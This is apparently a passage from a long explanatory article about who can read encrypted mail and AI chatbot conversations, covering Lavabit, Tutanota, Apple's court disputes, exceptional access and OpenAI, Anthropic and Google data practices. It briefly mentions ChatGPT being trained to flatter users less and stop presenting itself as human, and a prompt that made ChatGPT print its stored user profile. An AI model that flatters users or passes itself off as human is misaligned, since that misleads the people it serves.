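The web app needs a code check that the operator doesn't send again with each visit. Code Verify, a browser extension that Meta released in 2022 for WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, was an early attempt. *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* (Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Meta publishes a list of hashes, one for each script and stylesheet in a release, and sends Cloudflare a single hash of the whole list. When Bob opens WhatsApp in his browser, the extension hashes the files he receives, compares them with the list, and checks the list against Cloudflare's record. If someone alters the code only for Bob, it won't match unless they also get the altered version into Cloudflare's record. Code Verify doesn't protect him from malicious code that Meta includes in a release for everybody.

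The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that makes software for whistleblowers, has a tool called WEBCAT that is meant for any website that enrols. The site owner names the developers whose signatures count, and Bob's browser extension blocks any other code before it runs. This stops a hacker who controls the web server but doesn't have a developer's signing key, and a dishonest host who runs somebody else's software. It gives less protection when one company both writes the app and runs the server, as at Hushmail and Proton, because the company can sign an altered version itself, and then only the public record might expose it. WEBCAT is still experimental, and its Firefox page listed 32 users in June 2026.

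Even the tools that verify web apps have had serious flaws. *Trust on Reload* (2026) examined five of them and found more than a dozen bugs that could leak secrets such as decryption keys, with at least one in each tool.

Mozilla, Cloudflare, Meta and the Freedom of the Press Foundation are now working on a common standard, WAICT, that would build such checks into the browser. This partly answers Schneier's question about the verifier. Bob would have to trust his browser's maker, but he already does, since the browser has access to everything he types and reads on the web. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (May 2026) announced an early prototype in a test version of Firefox and called it "not a finished solution". Huigens co-wrote the 2026 slides on WAICT, so Proton has a part in the work it said it was waiting for. For now, someone who reads encrypted mail in an ordinary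 browser is trusting the server, much as Hushmail's Java users did.

### Metadata and the device itself

Even if Bob has the genuine program and the right keys, Proton can see who writes to him and when, as well as the subject lines. If he writes to a Gmail user without extra encryption, Google can read the message.

Metadata can be enough to identify someone. Poulsen first wrote to Hushmail in September 2007 about a different case, that of Max Butler, a hacker accused of credit card crimes. The US Secret Service had traced Butler using logs of the IP addresses that had connected to a Hushmail account. This didn't require decrypting his mail.

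In March 2026 the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported a similar case, in which Proton gave the Swiss authorities payment details for an Atlanta activist's account and they passed the details to the FBI under a legal assistance treaty. Proton received over 9,000 legal requests in 2025 and complied with about 89% of them. It can comply by handing over the account data it holds, so these figures don't measure how many mailboxes were readable.

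The user's device is a more common weak point. According to Proton's threat model, a compromised account or device is the most common type of compromise, and Proton Mail cannot guard against it. Malicious software on Bob's computer can record his passphrase as he types it and copy messages once he has opened them. Checking the web app's code or Alice's public key doesn't help, because both can be genuine on a compromised computer. The DEA used this method with its keylogger in Escondido.

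## What can a court make an operator do?

A court can usually make an operator hand over data it already stores. Some orders go further and require the operator to give up a key, to start copying messages it would otherwise encrypt, or to write new software. The more work an order demands, the less certain it is that the law allows it.

### Handing over stored data

The connection logs that led the Secret Service to Max Butler already existed when the request arrived, so Hushmail only had to copy them. Even so, it insisted on a Canadian court order. Smith wrote in an email to Poulsen that before issuing one, the judge had to find from sworn evidence that somebody had committed an offence and that Hushmail had evidence of it.

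An order like this covers only what the operator has, which may be just ciphertext. Much of what a court can get therefore depends on design decisions the operator made years earlier.

### Lavabit's keys

The best-known case of an order for a key involved Lavabit, a US email service with about 400,000 users that Ladar Levison owned and ran. On 28 June 2013 a federal magistrate judge issued an order under the Pen/Trap Statute, which covers metadata but not the contents of messages. The order allowed the FBI to attach a device to Lavabit's system and record, in real time, who was exchanging mail with one account holder and when. The published court record omits the target's name. *Lavabit Challenges Contempt Order in the Fourth Circuit* (Dissent, 2013) reposts an analysis by the law professor Orin Kerr, who identified the target as Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor.

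Levison eventually let the FBI install the device, but it was useless without Lavabit's keys because TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypted all traffic between Lavabit and its users. Judge Agee explained in the appeal opinion, *In re: Under Seal* (2014), that Lavabit had only five TLS key pairs, one for each mail protocol. Everyone who used the same protocol relied on the same pair, so the key that decrypted the target's connections also decrypted everyone else's. The device had to decrypt connections before it could identify the target's. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out in an appeal brief that the FBI would have to intercept and scan the data of 400,000 other people to find the target's.

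Levison had proposed a narrower method. He would record the target's login times, IP addresses and some message headers himself for $2,000, and deliver them at the end of the order's 60 days or as his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check whether Levison's records were accurate. On 16 July it obtained a warrant for the keys under the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on access to data that service providers hold.

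The trial judge called the warrant "very narrow, specific". He thought it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect other users' data, even though the keys would make this possible. The court ordered Levison to produce the keys by 2 August. He gave the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The court then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later he supplied the keys and shut Lavabit down.

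In April 2014 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding against Levison, but only because he had not raised his legal arguments in time. It did not decide whether a service has to hand over a key that opens every customer's traffic. Lavabit might well have lost that argument too. The US government argued in its brief that the device could not operate without the keys, and Kerr had written before the appeal that Lavabit faced "a very uphill battle".

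### Named accounts and master keys

According to Common Dreams (2014), which quotes the Guardian, Levison said he had given investigators access to individual accounts in the past, but that the live access the FBI wanted would have compromised the whole system. Smith described a similar rule at Hushmail, which accepted only orders whose effects it could limit to the accounts they named.

Hushmail could follow that rule because each user had a separate private key. The judge could tell from the accounts listed in the order whose mailboxes the police would open.

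Naming accounts in the order could not have had the same effect with Lavabit's TLS keys, because the keys worked on every account. Once the FBI had a copy, only its own restraint limited what it read, and Levison had no way to check what that was. Replacing the keys would have protected only later connections, and anyone who had recorded earlier traffic might still have been able to decrypt it.

Hushmail also had a TLS key, which protected the connections that carried its webmail users' passphrases. If the DEA had obtained that key and could intercept the traffic, it could have collected the passphrase of everyone who logged in. The limit to named accounts therefore depended on both what the court asked for and how Hushmail stored its mail. As of November 2007, the company had never had to defend that limit in court.

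### Copying Tutanota's incoming mail

Levison's rejected offer was to collect one user's data himself and leave everyone else's alone. German courts have ordered Tutanota, an encrypted email service, to do this.

When one Tutanota user writes to another, the sender's device encrypts the message and the company cannot read it. Ordinary mail from other services arrives unencrypted, and Tutanota's server encrypts it before storing it, so the server briefly has the plaintext. In 2020 the Regional Court of Cologne ordered the company to copy one account's unencrypted incoming and outgoing mail at that point. Pfau (2021), a co-founder of Tutanota, objected in *Enough Is Enough* that the law behind the order applied to internet access providers, not email services, and feared that courts might use the order as a precedent for attacking end-to-end encryption.

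The order had little immediate effect. Techdirt's *German Court Orders Encrypted Email Service Tutanota To Backdoor One Account* reports that the case concerned attempted extortion and that the account no longer seemed to be in use. Tutanota had to build a monitoring function, but it would copy only new mail as it arrived, leaving old messages encrypted. At Hushmail, by contrast, Bob's captured passphrase opened 400 old messages.

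Tutanota also fought a separate order, which a federal judge had issued in April 2020 in an investigation into terrorist financing. It covered two addresses for three months. The company answered that it could no longer comply, because it had stopped collecting traffic data and had removed the means of monitoring mail from its system. In BGH (2021), Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the company's appeal. (Vavra, in *Court rules encrypted email provider Tutanota must monitor messages in blackmail case*, treats the two cases as one.)

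The legal basis was section 100a of the German code of criminal procedure, which requires anyone who provides a telecommunications service to make court-approved surveillance possible. Tutanota argued that it did not provide such a service. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's highest court had ruled that a webmail service that does not also provide internet access falls outside the EU's definition. The German judges replied that the code does not have to use the same definition as telecoms regulation. They also reasoned that usually only the mailbox provider can give the police effective access to a suspect's mail, because the suspect can check it from any number of internet connections.

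The judges separated the duty to keep surveillance equipment ready, which telecoms law imposes on certain companies, from the duty to help when an order arrives. The second duty applies whether or not a company has prepared, so Tutanota did not escape it by removing the function. The ruling did not require Tutanota to decrypt end-to-end encrypted mail, which the company told Vavra it could not do.

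### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone and a warrant to search it, but not the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple had no key to hand over, so the FBI wanted the company to write software that would let agents guess without limit.

On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the request under the All Writs Act, an old law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the automatic erasing, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the software's delays between guesses. At ten guesses a second, a computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 17 minutes. With automatic erasing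 on, the FBI would have had only ten guesses, and a one in a thousand chance of finding the passcode.

The order suggested a digitally signed software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could load the file at its own premises and give the FBI remote access. Apple could also propose another method, charge a reasonable cost, and object within five business days.

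According to National Law Review's summary, prosecutors argued that Apple had designed the phone so that only Apple could help, that the work would not be an unreasonable burden, and that the FBI could not get past the phone's security without Apple's help. Apple replied that the All Writs Act did not allow the government to "conscript and commandeer" a company, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). Apple also warned about the precedent, predicting that it would "only be a matter of days" before another prosecutor sought a similar order, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software*.

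Apple's claim that the software would amount to a backdoor into all such phones was less convincing, because a thief who stole the finished file could not have changed the identifier without invalidating Apple's signature. But Apple could easily have made a second file for a second phone, and prosecutors already had more phones they wanted unlocked. In New York, they wanted Apple to bypass the lock screen on the phone of Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine dealer. Apple had complied with earlier orders to help with searches, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, but this time the judge, James Orenstein, asked whether the law allowed it. He refused the government's request less than two weeks after Pym had issued her order.

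No higher court settled the disagreement. On 28 March the government announced that it had got into the San Bernardino phone without Apple's help, and Pym cancelled her order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

### The UK's notices to Apple

Apple's dispute with the British government is about a standing ability to read people's data, which the police and intelligence agencies could use in future cases. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a government minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, give a company a *technical capability notice*. This secret notice requires the company to be able to help with surveillance when it receives a warrant.

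Early in 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had served Apple with a secret notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, the strictest iCloud setting, under which only the user's devices have the keys to most data, including backups. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that February and brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) says that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting. Apple would not have needed to break any encryption to do this. New British users stay on the default setting, where Apple has the keys, so an ordinary demand for stored data can produce plaintext.

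In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new order applied only to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

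The secrecy of the notice was also disputed. According to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), two members of the US Congress wrote in a letter that the British government had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the tribunal had inferred that the government authorised some of the press briefings, so enemies would learn little from a confirmation.

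The notice's text is still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. For now, new users in Britain cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline by the day of the ruling.

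### Is a court order an insider attack?

The judge in Lavabit's case and other critics blamed the company for designing a service that resisted court orders. They asked why engineers should be allowed to do that if the orders are legitimate. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten answered in *A Court Order is an Insider Attack*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

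Felten imagined a second company, Guavabit. At Lavabit, an employee receives a court order, copies a user's data and gives it to the government. At Guavabit, an employee receives a bribe or a threat from a drug cartel, copies a user's data and gives it to the cartel. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The two employees do the same thing: they copy user data and give it to an outsider.
2. Only the employee's motive and the data's destination differ, and the company's technology can detect neither.
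3. A technical measure that prevents one of these disclosures will therefore prevent the other.
4. Insider attacks are common and harmful, so a well-run service has good reason to prevent them.
5. A well-run service therefore has good reason to adopt measures that also block court orders.

Felten thought Lavabit's real weakness was that it offered too little resistance, because it had a master key it could hand over. He wrote that Lavabit closed rather than give up the key, but Agee's opinion records that Levison did hand over the keys.

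The third step is too strong. Don Lindsay, commenting on the post, suggested a system in which several employees must cooperate to extract data. The cartel would have to bribe all of them, but a court could order the company to assemble them, so the system would stop most rogue employees and hardly hinder a court. The argument does work in the other direction. If nobody at the company can read the mail, even with the owner's permission, then neither a court nor a cartel can get it through the company.

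So an operator can prevent many, but not all, insider attacks without resisting courts. Shared control does not help when the owner is threatened or when an intruder has taken over the whole system. It also would not stop a company from selling its users' data or finding new uses for it, a temptation Felten mentioned, if the employees who share control follow the owner's instructions. Someone worried about these cases has a good reason to want client-side encryption, unrelated to hiding from the police.

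A more basic reply is that a court order differs from a bribe in ways that matter even if a server can't detect them. A judge has to authorise the order, it names a target, and the company can ask another court to review it. Felten could accept this, since he was defending the engineers' design choice and did not claim that court orders were wrong. But if these safeguards work, the reply weakens the case for blocking every kind of access.

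Legal safeguards worked unevenly in the cases above. Tutanota got a full review from Germany's highest criminal court and lost, and the orders it received covered one account and two addresses. In Lavabit's case, judges limited what the FBI was supposed to do with the keys, but not what the keys could decrypt. Levison, who had no lawyer for part of the case, lost his chance of a ruling on the main question. In Britain, nearly two years passed before the public could be sure that the notice existed.

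Engineers can make narrow orders easier to carry out. Many servers now use *forward secrecy*, agreeing on a temporary key for each TLS connection and then deleting it. Gordon Mohr, another commenter, noticed that an operator could comply precisely by saving one user's temporary keys and giving the police only those. The main TLS key would no longer decrypt recorded traffic, though anyone with it could still impersonate the server.

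A narrow method can also be deliberately slow. David Collier-Brown wrote in the same discussion that library software normally deletes the record of a loan when the reader returns the book. A library under court order can still look up one reader's loans each day and write them down. This is practical for one suspect but far too laborious for a whole town, which discourages mass surveillance.

### The debate over exceptional access

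Security researchers use the term *exceptional access* for a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data when the law allows it. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve other researchers, including Schneier, argued against requiring it. They warned that services would have to give up good practices such as forward secrecy, because someone would need to keep keys that the software now deletes. The access mechanism would also make systems more complex and so add flaws. Whoever stored the keys would become a target for criminals and foreign spies. The researchers could cite a case in Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping features of Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

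After the tribunal's ruling, the British government gave the opposing argument in a statement that Martin quotes in full. It said that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals "cannot be allowed to operate beyond the reach of the law". A judge can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, parcels or car, and the government sees no reason to treat online data differently. It added that strict safeguards apply, that it never has direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and judges, not company boards, should make these decisions.

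The point about who decides is serious. When Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, it put some evidence out of reach of every court, including some that investigators could previously get with a warrant, without a vote by any legislature. The comparison with a house search is weaker. The police can search Bob's house without the builder keeping a key to every house on the street, but the notice requires something closer to that, because Apple has to be able to open the accounts of people nobody suspects yet.

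Michael Donnelly, in another comment on Felten's post, argued that a government may demand information but not work, so it may not order somebody to change a secure system. Another commenter answered that governments already tell accountants and meat processors how to do their jobs. Donnelly's limit also conflicts with the position of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which expects a mail provider to make surveillance possible even after the provider has removed the equipment. A better test is probably how many people the change exposes. Copying one Tutanota account's incoming mail exposes the account holder and their correspondents, while withdrawing Advanced Data Protection leaves a whole country's users with weaker protection against thieves and rogue employees as well as the police.

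It is hard to establish how much investigators lose without exceptional access. The FBI got into the San Bernardino phone by other means, but it could not have counted on that when it went to court, and a method that works on one phone may fail on another. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a 2018 essay that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew access existed. If so, exceptional access would keep producing evidence after it became public knowledge.

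The same officials proposed a method without a master key, in which the operator silently adds an investigator to a suspect's encrypted chat as an extra recipient. This could be limited to named accounts, as Hushmail's disclosures were. But the suspect's app normally announces new participants, so the operator would have to change it to hide this one. Everyone else uses the same app, so they would have to trust the operator not to add a hidden participant to their chats.

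## Who can read a conversation with an AI model?

The operator of an AI model is one of the participants in a conversation with it. A mail service can carry Alice's message to Bob without understanding it, because only Bob has to read it. But when Bob asks ChatGPT about a lump on his neck, a program on OpenAI's servers needs his words to answer him. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* calls the company an "endpoint" of the conversation. End-to-end encryption between Bob and OpenAI would stop other people from reading their messages, but OpenAI could still read both sides.

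### Why the model needs plaintext

Software first cuts Bob's question into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The model combines these numbers with its weights to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The result depends on the exact tokens in Bob's question. If his laptop sent AES ciphertext, the model would receive what looks like random characters instead of a question. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data, but it is far too slow for a large chatbot.

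Hushmail's server needed plaintext only because the company had moved decryption there from its users' computers. But Bob can't run ChatGPT on his laptop instead of on OpenAI's servers, because the laptop isn't powerful enough for the largest AI models and OpenAI wouldn't give him a copy of its best ones.

The server also has to process old messages again. A model doesn't remember a chat between replies, so the service supplies the earlier messages each time. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), its chatbot Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context even when the user has turned off saved history.

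An operator in this position can alter a conversation as well as read it. Bob can check Alice's signature on a message, but he has no independent copy of what the model wrote, so he can't tell if someone who controls the server has changed a sentence of the answer.

### Bob's question, from laptop to deletion

Suppose Bob has a free personal account. He asks about the lump on 1 March 2026 and deletes the chat the next day.

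Anyone who can get into his laptop or account can read the question. HTTPS encrypts it on the way to the server, so an eavesdropper learns only that he is using ChatGPT. The server then handles it as plaintext, along with his IP address, device type and general location. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), hosting and cloud companies may also access, process or store his data on OpenAI's instructions. The policy also allows OpenAI to monitor any content on its platforms for misuse.

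The company then stores the chat. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI both encrypt stored conversations, but their systems have to be able to decrypt them because users expect to find their old chats when they log in on a new phone.

OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside contractors read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help users and fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of the last of these. OpenAI says it logs all such access.

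Anthropic says that by default its employees "cannot access" conversations, except when a user shares a chat as feedback or safety staff are enforcing its rules. "Cannot" refers to the permissions Anthropic gives its staff, since the company has the means to decrypt conversations. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, a small number of people involved in training also see them after software has separated the chats from the users' IDs, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

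At Google, trained reviewers, some of whom work for other companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops reviews meant to improve Google's services, but people may still read the chats for safety reasons.

The table compares the three companies' terms for personal accounts.

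| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user allows it | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
| Deletion by the user | Takes up to 30 days | Takes up to 30 days | Does not remove chats that people have reviewed |
| Longer retention | De-identified chats; chats needed for security or legal reasons | Up to 5 years for training; 2 years for flagged chats and 7 for their safety scores | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
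| Private mode | Temporary chat: no training, copy kept up to 30 days | Incognito chat: no training | Temporary chat: no training, copy kept 72 hours |

OpenAI would normally remove Bob's question by 1 April. So would Anthropic, but if its software had flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* would allow the company to keep the text until 2028 and the safety score until 2033. If a Google reviewer had read the question before Bob deleted it, Google could keep a copy until 2029, separate from his account. A question about a lump is unlikely to be flagged as misuse, but a novelist's question about how a character might poison somebody could be.

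Anthropic won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat stays in training runs that have already begun and in models already trained on it.

The companies can also change these terms. In 2025 Anthropic started asking users whether it could train on their chats, and *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms and choose. Anthropic could already read the chats, so it needed no new technical access to do this. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026, several of them minor, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded another in September 2026. If only Bob's device had the key to his old chats, the company could not read them even if it changed its policy.

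By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business accounts. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, some business customers can control their own encryption keys. But the administrator of a company's ChatGPT account may be able to read what employees write there.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as if it were human.

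The contractors don't see usernames, but Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of the user's "memories", the details ChatGPT has stored from earlier chats. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier (2025) shared a prompt that made ChatGPT print its stored profile of a paying user, with headings that included "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights" and "Helpful User Insights". The contractors may see less than this profile contained.

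OpenAI first runs the chats through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information. OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. The filter might delete Bob's phone number but leave in the fact that he is the only vet in his village.

Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company didn't answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. OpenAI had disclosed the practice before the story came out. A June 2026 copy of its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* listed improving models among the reasons for human access. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), where a curious user would probably look first, doesn't mention human readers. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor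 somewhere" analysing their conversations.

Hushmail had also made a disclosure in its help pages that new users could easily miss, but its marketing contradicted those pages. On its current help page, OpenAI tells users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed.

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than said the same of email. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances.

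European law may require clearer notice. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient can identify them. Constantin concludes that OpenAI owed users this notice even if the contractors couldn't tell who wrote a prompt. But the ruling was about a different organisation, and it doesn't settle whether a help page is enough.

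Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. According to Constantin, the review covers users who have switched the setting on, and Anthropic removes account identifiers first.

Conversations sometimes reach the public. Tronco (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that seemingly private conversations with Claude appeared in Google's search results in July 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an option that let people find shared ChatGPT conversations through Google.

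### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The largest known legal demand for chatbot conversations came in a civil lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted users' chats as evidence of what ChatGPT produces.

In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. This suspended the company's promise to delete such chats within 30 days, even for users who had nothing to do with the case, but the order didn't give any conversations to anyone outside the company. OpenAI later said it had fought the order and restored users' ability to delete their chats.

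The publishers also asked for copies of conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and then 20 million. He wrote that OpenAI picked the 20 million at random from personal-account conversations dated between December 2022 and November 2024. A court order already covered this sample when Stuckey wrote on 12 November 2025, and OpenAI said it was taking steps to comply while it continued to appeal.

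OpenAI planned to remove names, passwords and other identifying details, and to push for the Times's outside lawyers and their consultants to view the chats only in a secure environment. The Times could not publish them outside the court process. These protections apply only after somebody has decided to disclose the chats. Hushmail's rule about named accounts let a judge ask what evidence there was against each account holder, whereas nobody suspected the people in OpenAI's sample of anything.

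OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that might contain text from Times articles. The Times refused. Levison's offer to collect the data at Lavabit had failed for a similar reason, because the other side would have had to trust the operator's work. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers now accuse OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, and they have asked the judge to punish it.

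If they are right, a narrow search by OpenAI would have been a poor substitute for the full sample. But the accusation also shows how badly users' and litigants' interests can conflict, since deleting a log protects the person who wrote it and may destroy evidence against the company.

In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in a low number, and a count of exact copies leaves out summaries and paraphrases, which the publishers may also care about. Still, the count suggests that the great majority of these chats had no bearing on verbatim copying. At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20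 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Requests from the police

The police ask for far fewer conversations, or at least did in 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at a dinner that law enforcement demands for customer data were "like double digits a year, but growing". Proton, a much smaller service, received thousands of legal requests that year. Altman's figure was informal and is probably out of date, since ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in November 2025 to 1.2 billion by September 2026.

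A warrant for Bob's saved chats would be easier to carry out than the order Hushmail received. Hushmail had to find a way around its own encryption, but OpenAI can look up Bob's account and copy his chats. If Bob has saved three years of conversations, the police could get all of them on the first day, along with his stored memories.

Hushmail insisted on a court order, but OpenAI doesn't always require one. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data with government authorities to protect people's safety, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. There are good reasons for some of this discretion, for example if a user describes a plan to kill somebody, but it means the number of warrants would understate how often chats could reach the police.

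Altman has argued for an "AI privilege", which would give conversations with a chatbot some of the legal protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have. This would limit what the authorities could demand, but OpenAI and its contractors could still read the chats.

### A plan for encryption, and a PIN

In his November 2025 post, Stuckey said OpenAI's long-term plans included client-side encryption for messages with ChatGPT, to make private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". He gave no date. Altman had earlier suggested starting with temporary chats, which make sense as a first step because OpenAI doesn't use them for history, new memories or training.

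The same paragraph of the post described an exception in which automated systems would look for safety problems and a small team of people might review the most serious ones, such as threats to someone's life. But if reviewers can read even a few chats, either the system gives OpenAI a readable copy or OpenAI has a way to decrypt them. Stuckey didn't explain which. Users would have to trust that the software sent reviewers only the cases it was meant to, much as Hushmail's users had to trust its login program.

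On 20 October 2026, OpenAI began to release a much simpler privacy feature, Locked Chats. A user can move a conversation into a separate area that opens with a four-digit PIN or, on some phones, a face or fingerprint. The chat no longer appears in the ordinary history or in search. OpenAI says the feature is for people who share a screen or device.

According to Tronco's article, the lock adds no end-to-end encryption and no separate encrypted store. OpenAI keeps a locked chat for as long as any other chat, and still trains on it if the user's settings allow. The PIN would stop a family member who picks up Bob's unlocked laptop, but a rogue employee, a court or a contractor would have the same access as they would without the lock.

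If Bob forgets his PIN and resets it, he permanently loses his locked chats, and OpenAI's support staff can't recover them. Users could mistake this for client-side encryption, which has the same drawback because nobody else has the key. With Locked Chats, however, the loss is a rule that OpenAI has built into the service. A four-digit PIN would also make a poor encryption key because, as with the San Bernardino iPhone, a computer could quickly try every possible PIN unless something limited the number of guesses.

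### What Bob's device could encrypt

Client-side encryption could protect Bob's saved chats, even though the model needs plaintext to answer a new question. His phone could encrypt the chats with a key that it never sends to OpenAI, so OpenAI would store only ciphertext. If every user's chats were stored this way, the order in the Times case would have produced 20 million unreadable files.

When Bob adds a question to one of these chats, his phone decrypts the chat and sends it to the server with the question. The server gives the plaintext to the model, returns the answer, and then has to delete everything. A dishonest employee could save a copy before the server does this, and a court might order OpenAI to save one.

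The damage would be smaller than at Hushmail, where one login exposed all 400 of Bob's old messages. OpenAI's server would receive only the chat he reopened and whatever he sent later. This advantage shrinks if ChatGPT's memory feature draws on many old chats to answer each question. If Bob used ChatGPT in a browser, OpenAI would also supply the program that handled his key, creating the same problems as Hushmail's applet and Proton's web app.

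The design would also have disadvantages for OpenAI. Barczentewicz notes in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* that without access to conversations, the company might find it harder to train new models, offer memory or sell some kinds of advertising. OpenAI already shows personalised ads to users on its Free and Go plans. Barczentewicz thinks OpenAI can overcome such limits, but with more effort and more involvement from users.

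Barczentewicz also doubts that encryption would be safe from the courts for long. OpenAI can't hand over chats it can't read, but the authorities might force it to weaken the encryption for future chats, unless the law forbids that. An AI privilege would therefore protect client-side encryption, which would in turn keep saved chats out of reach of employees and thieves, whom a legal privilege does little to stop.

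Neither would hide a new question from the server while the model processes it. Hiding it would take special hardware, like that used in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which is meant to process requests without letting Apple read them.

### ChatGPT in Bob's text messages

Conversations between two people can also reach an AI company. On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plugin that lets ChatGPT search old texts in the Messages app on a Mac, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. The permissions it needs include Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives an app access to most of the files on the computer (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*).

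Many of these texts are end-to-end encrypted. The plugin reads Alice's messages after Bob's Mac has decrypted them, so it doesn't need to break the encryption. Bob has agreed to this, but Alice hasn't, and her phone won't notify her.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads texts only when the user's request requires them, and that it doesn't upload or index the whole history. Its desktop app also stores conversations on the Mac by default. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* points out that OpenAI still processes the conversation whenever someone uses ChatGPT. If Bob asks for a summary of his chat with Alice, the model on OpenAI's servers needs the relevant messages in readable form. If he then saves the ChatGPT conversation online, the texts in it can stay there until he deletes it, and may also be used in ChatGPT's memories.

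Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that the plugin was "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. Walsh's most concrete worry is that investigators who can't get a message from Apple could use a "side door" and ask OpenAI for a copy. That is possible only if OpenAI has kept one. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found "spyware" a little too strong, because the feature is off by default and the user has to grant access, but still saw a significant risk.

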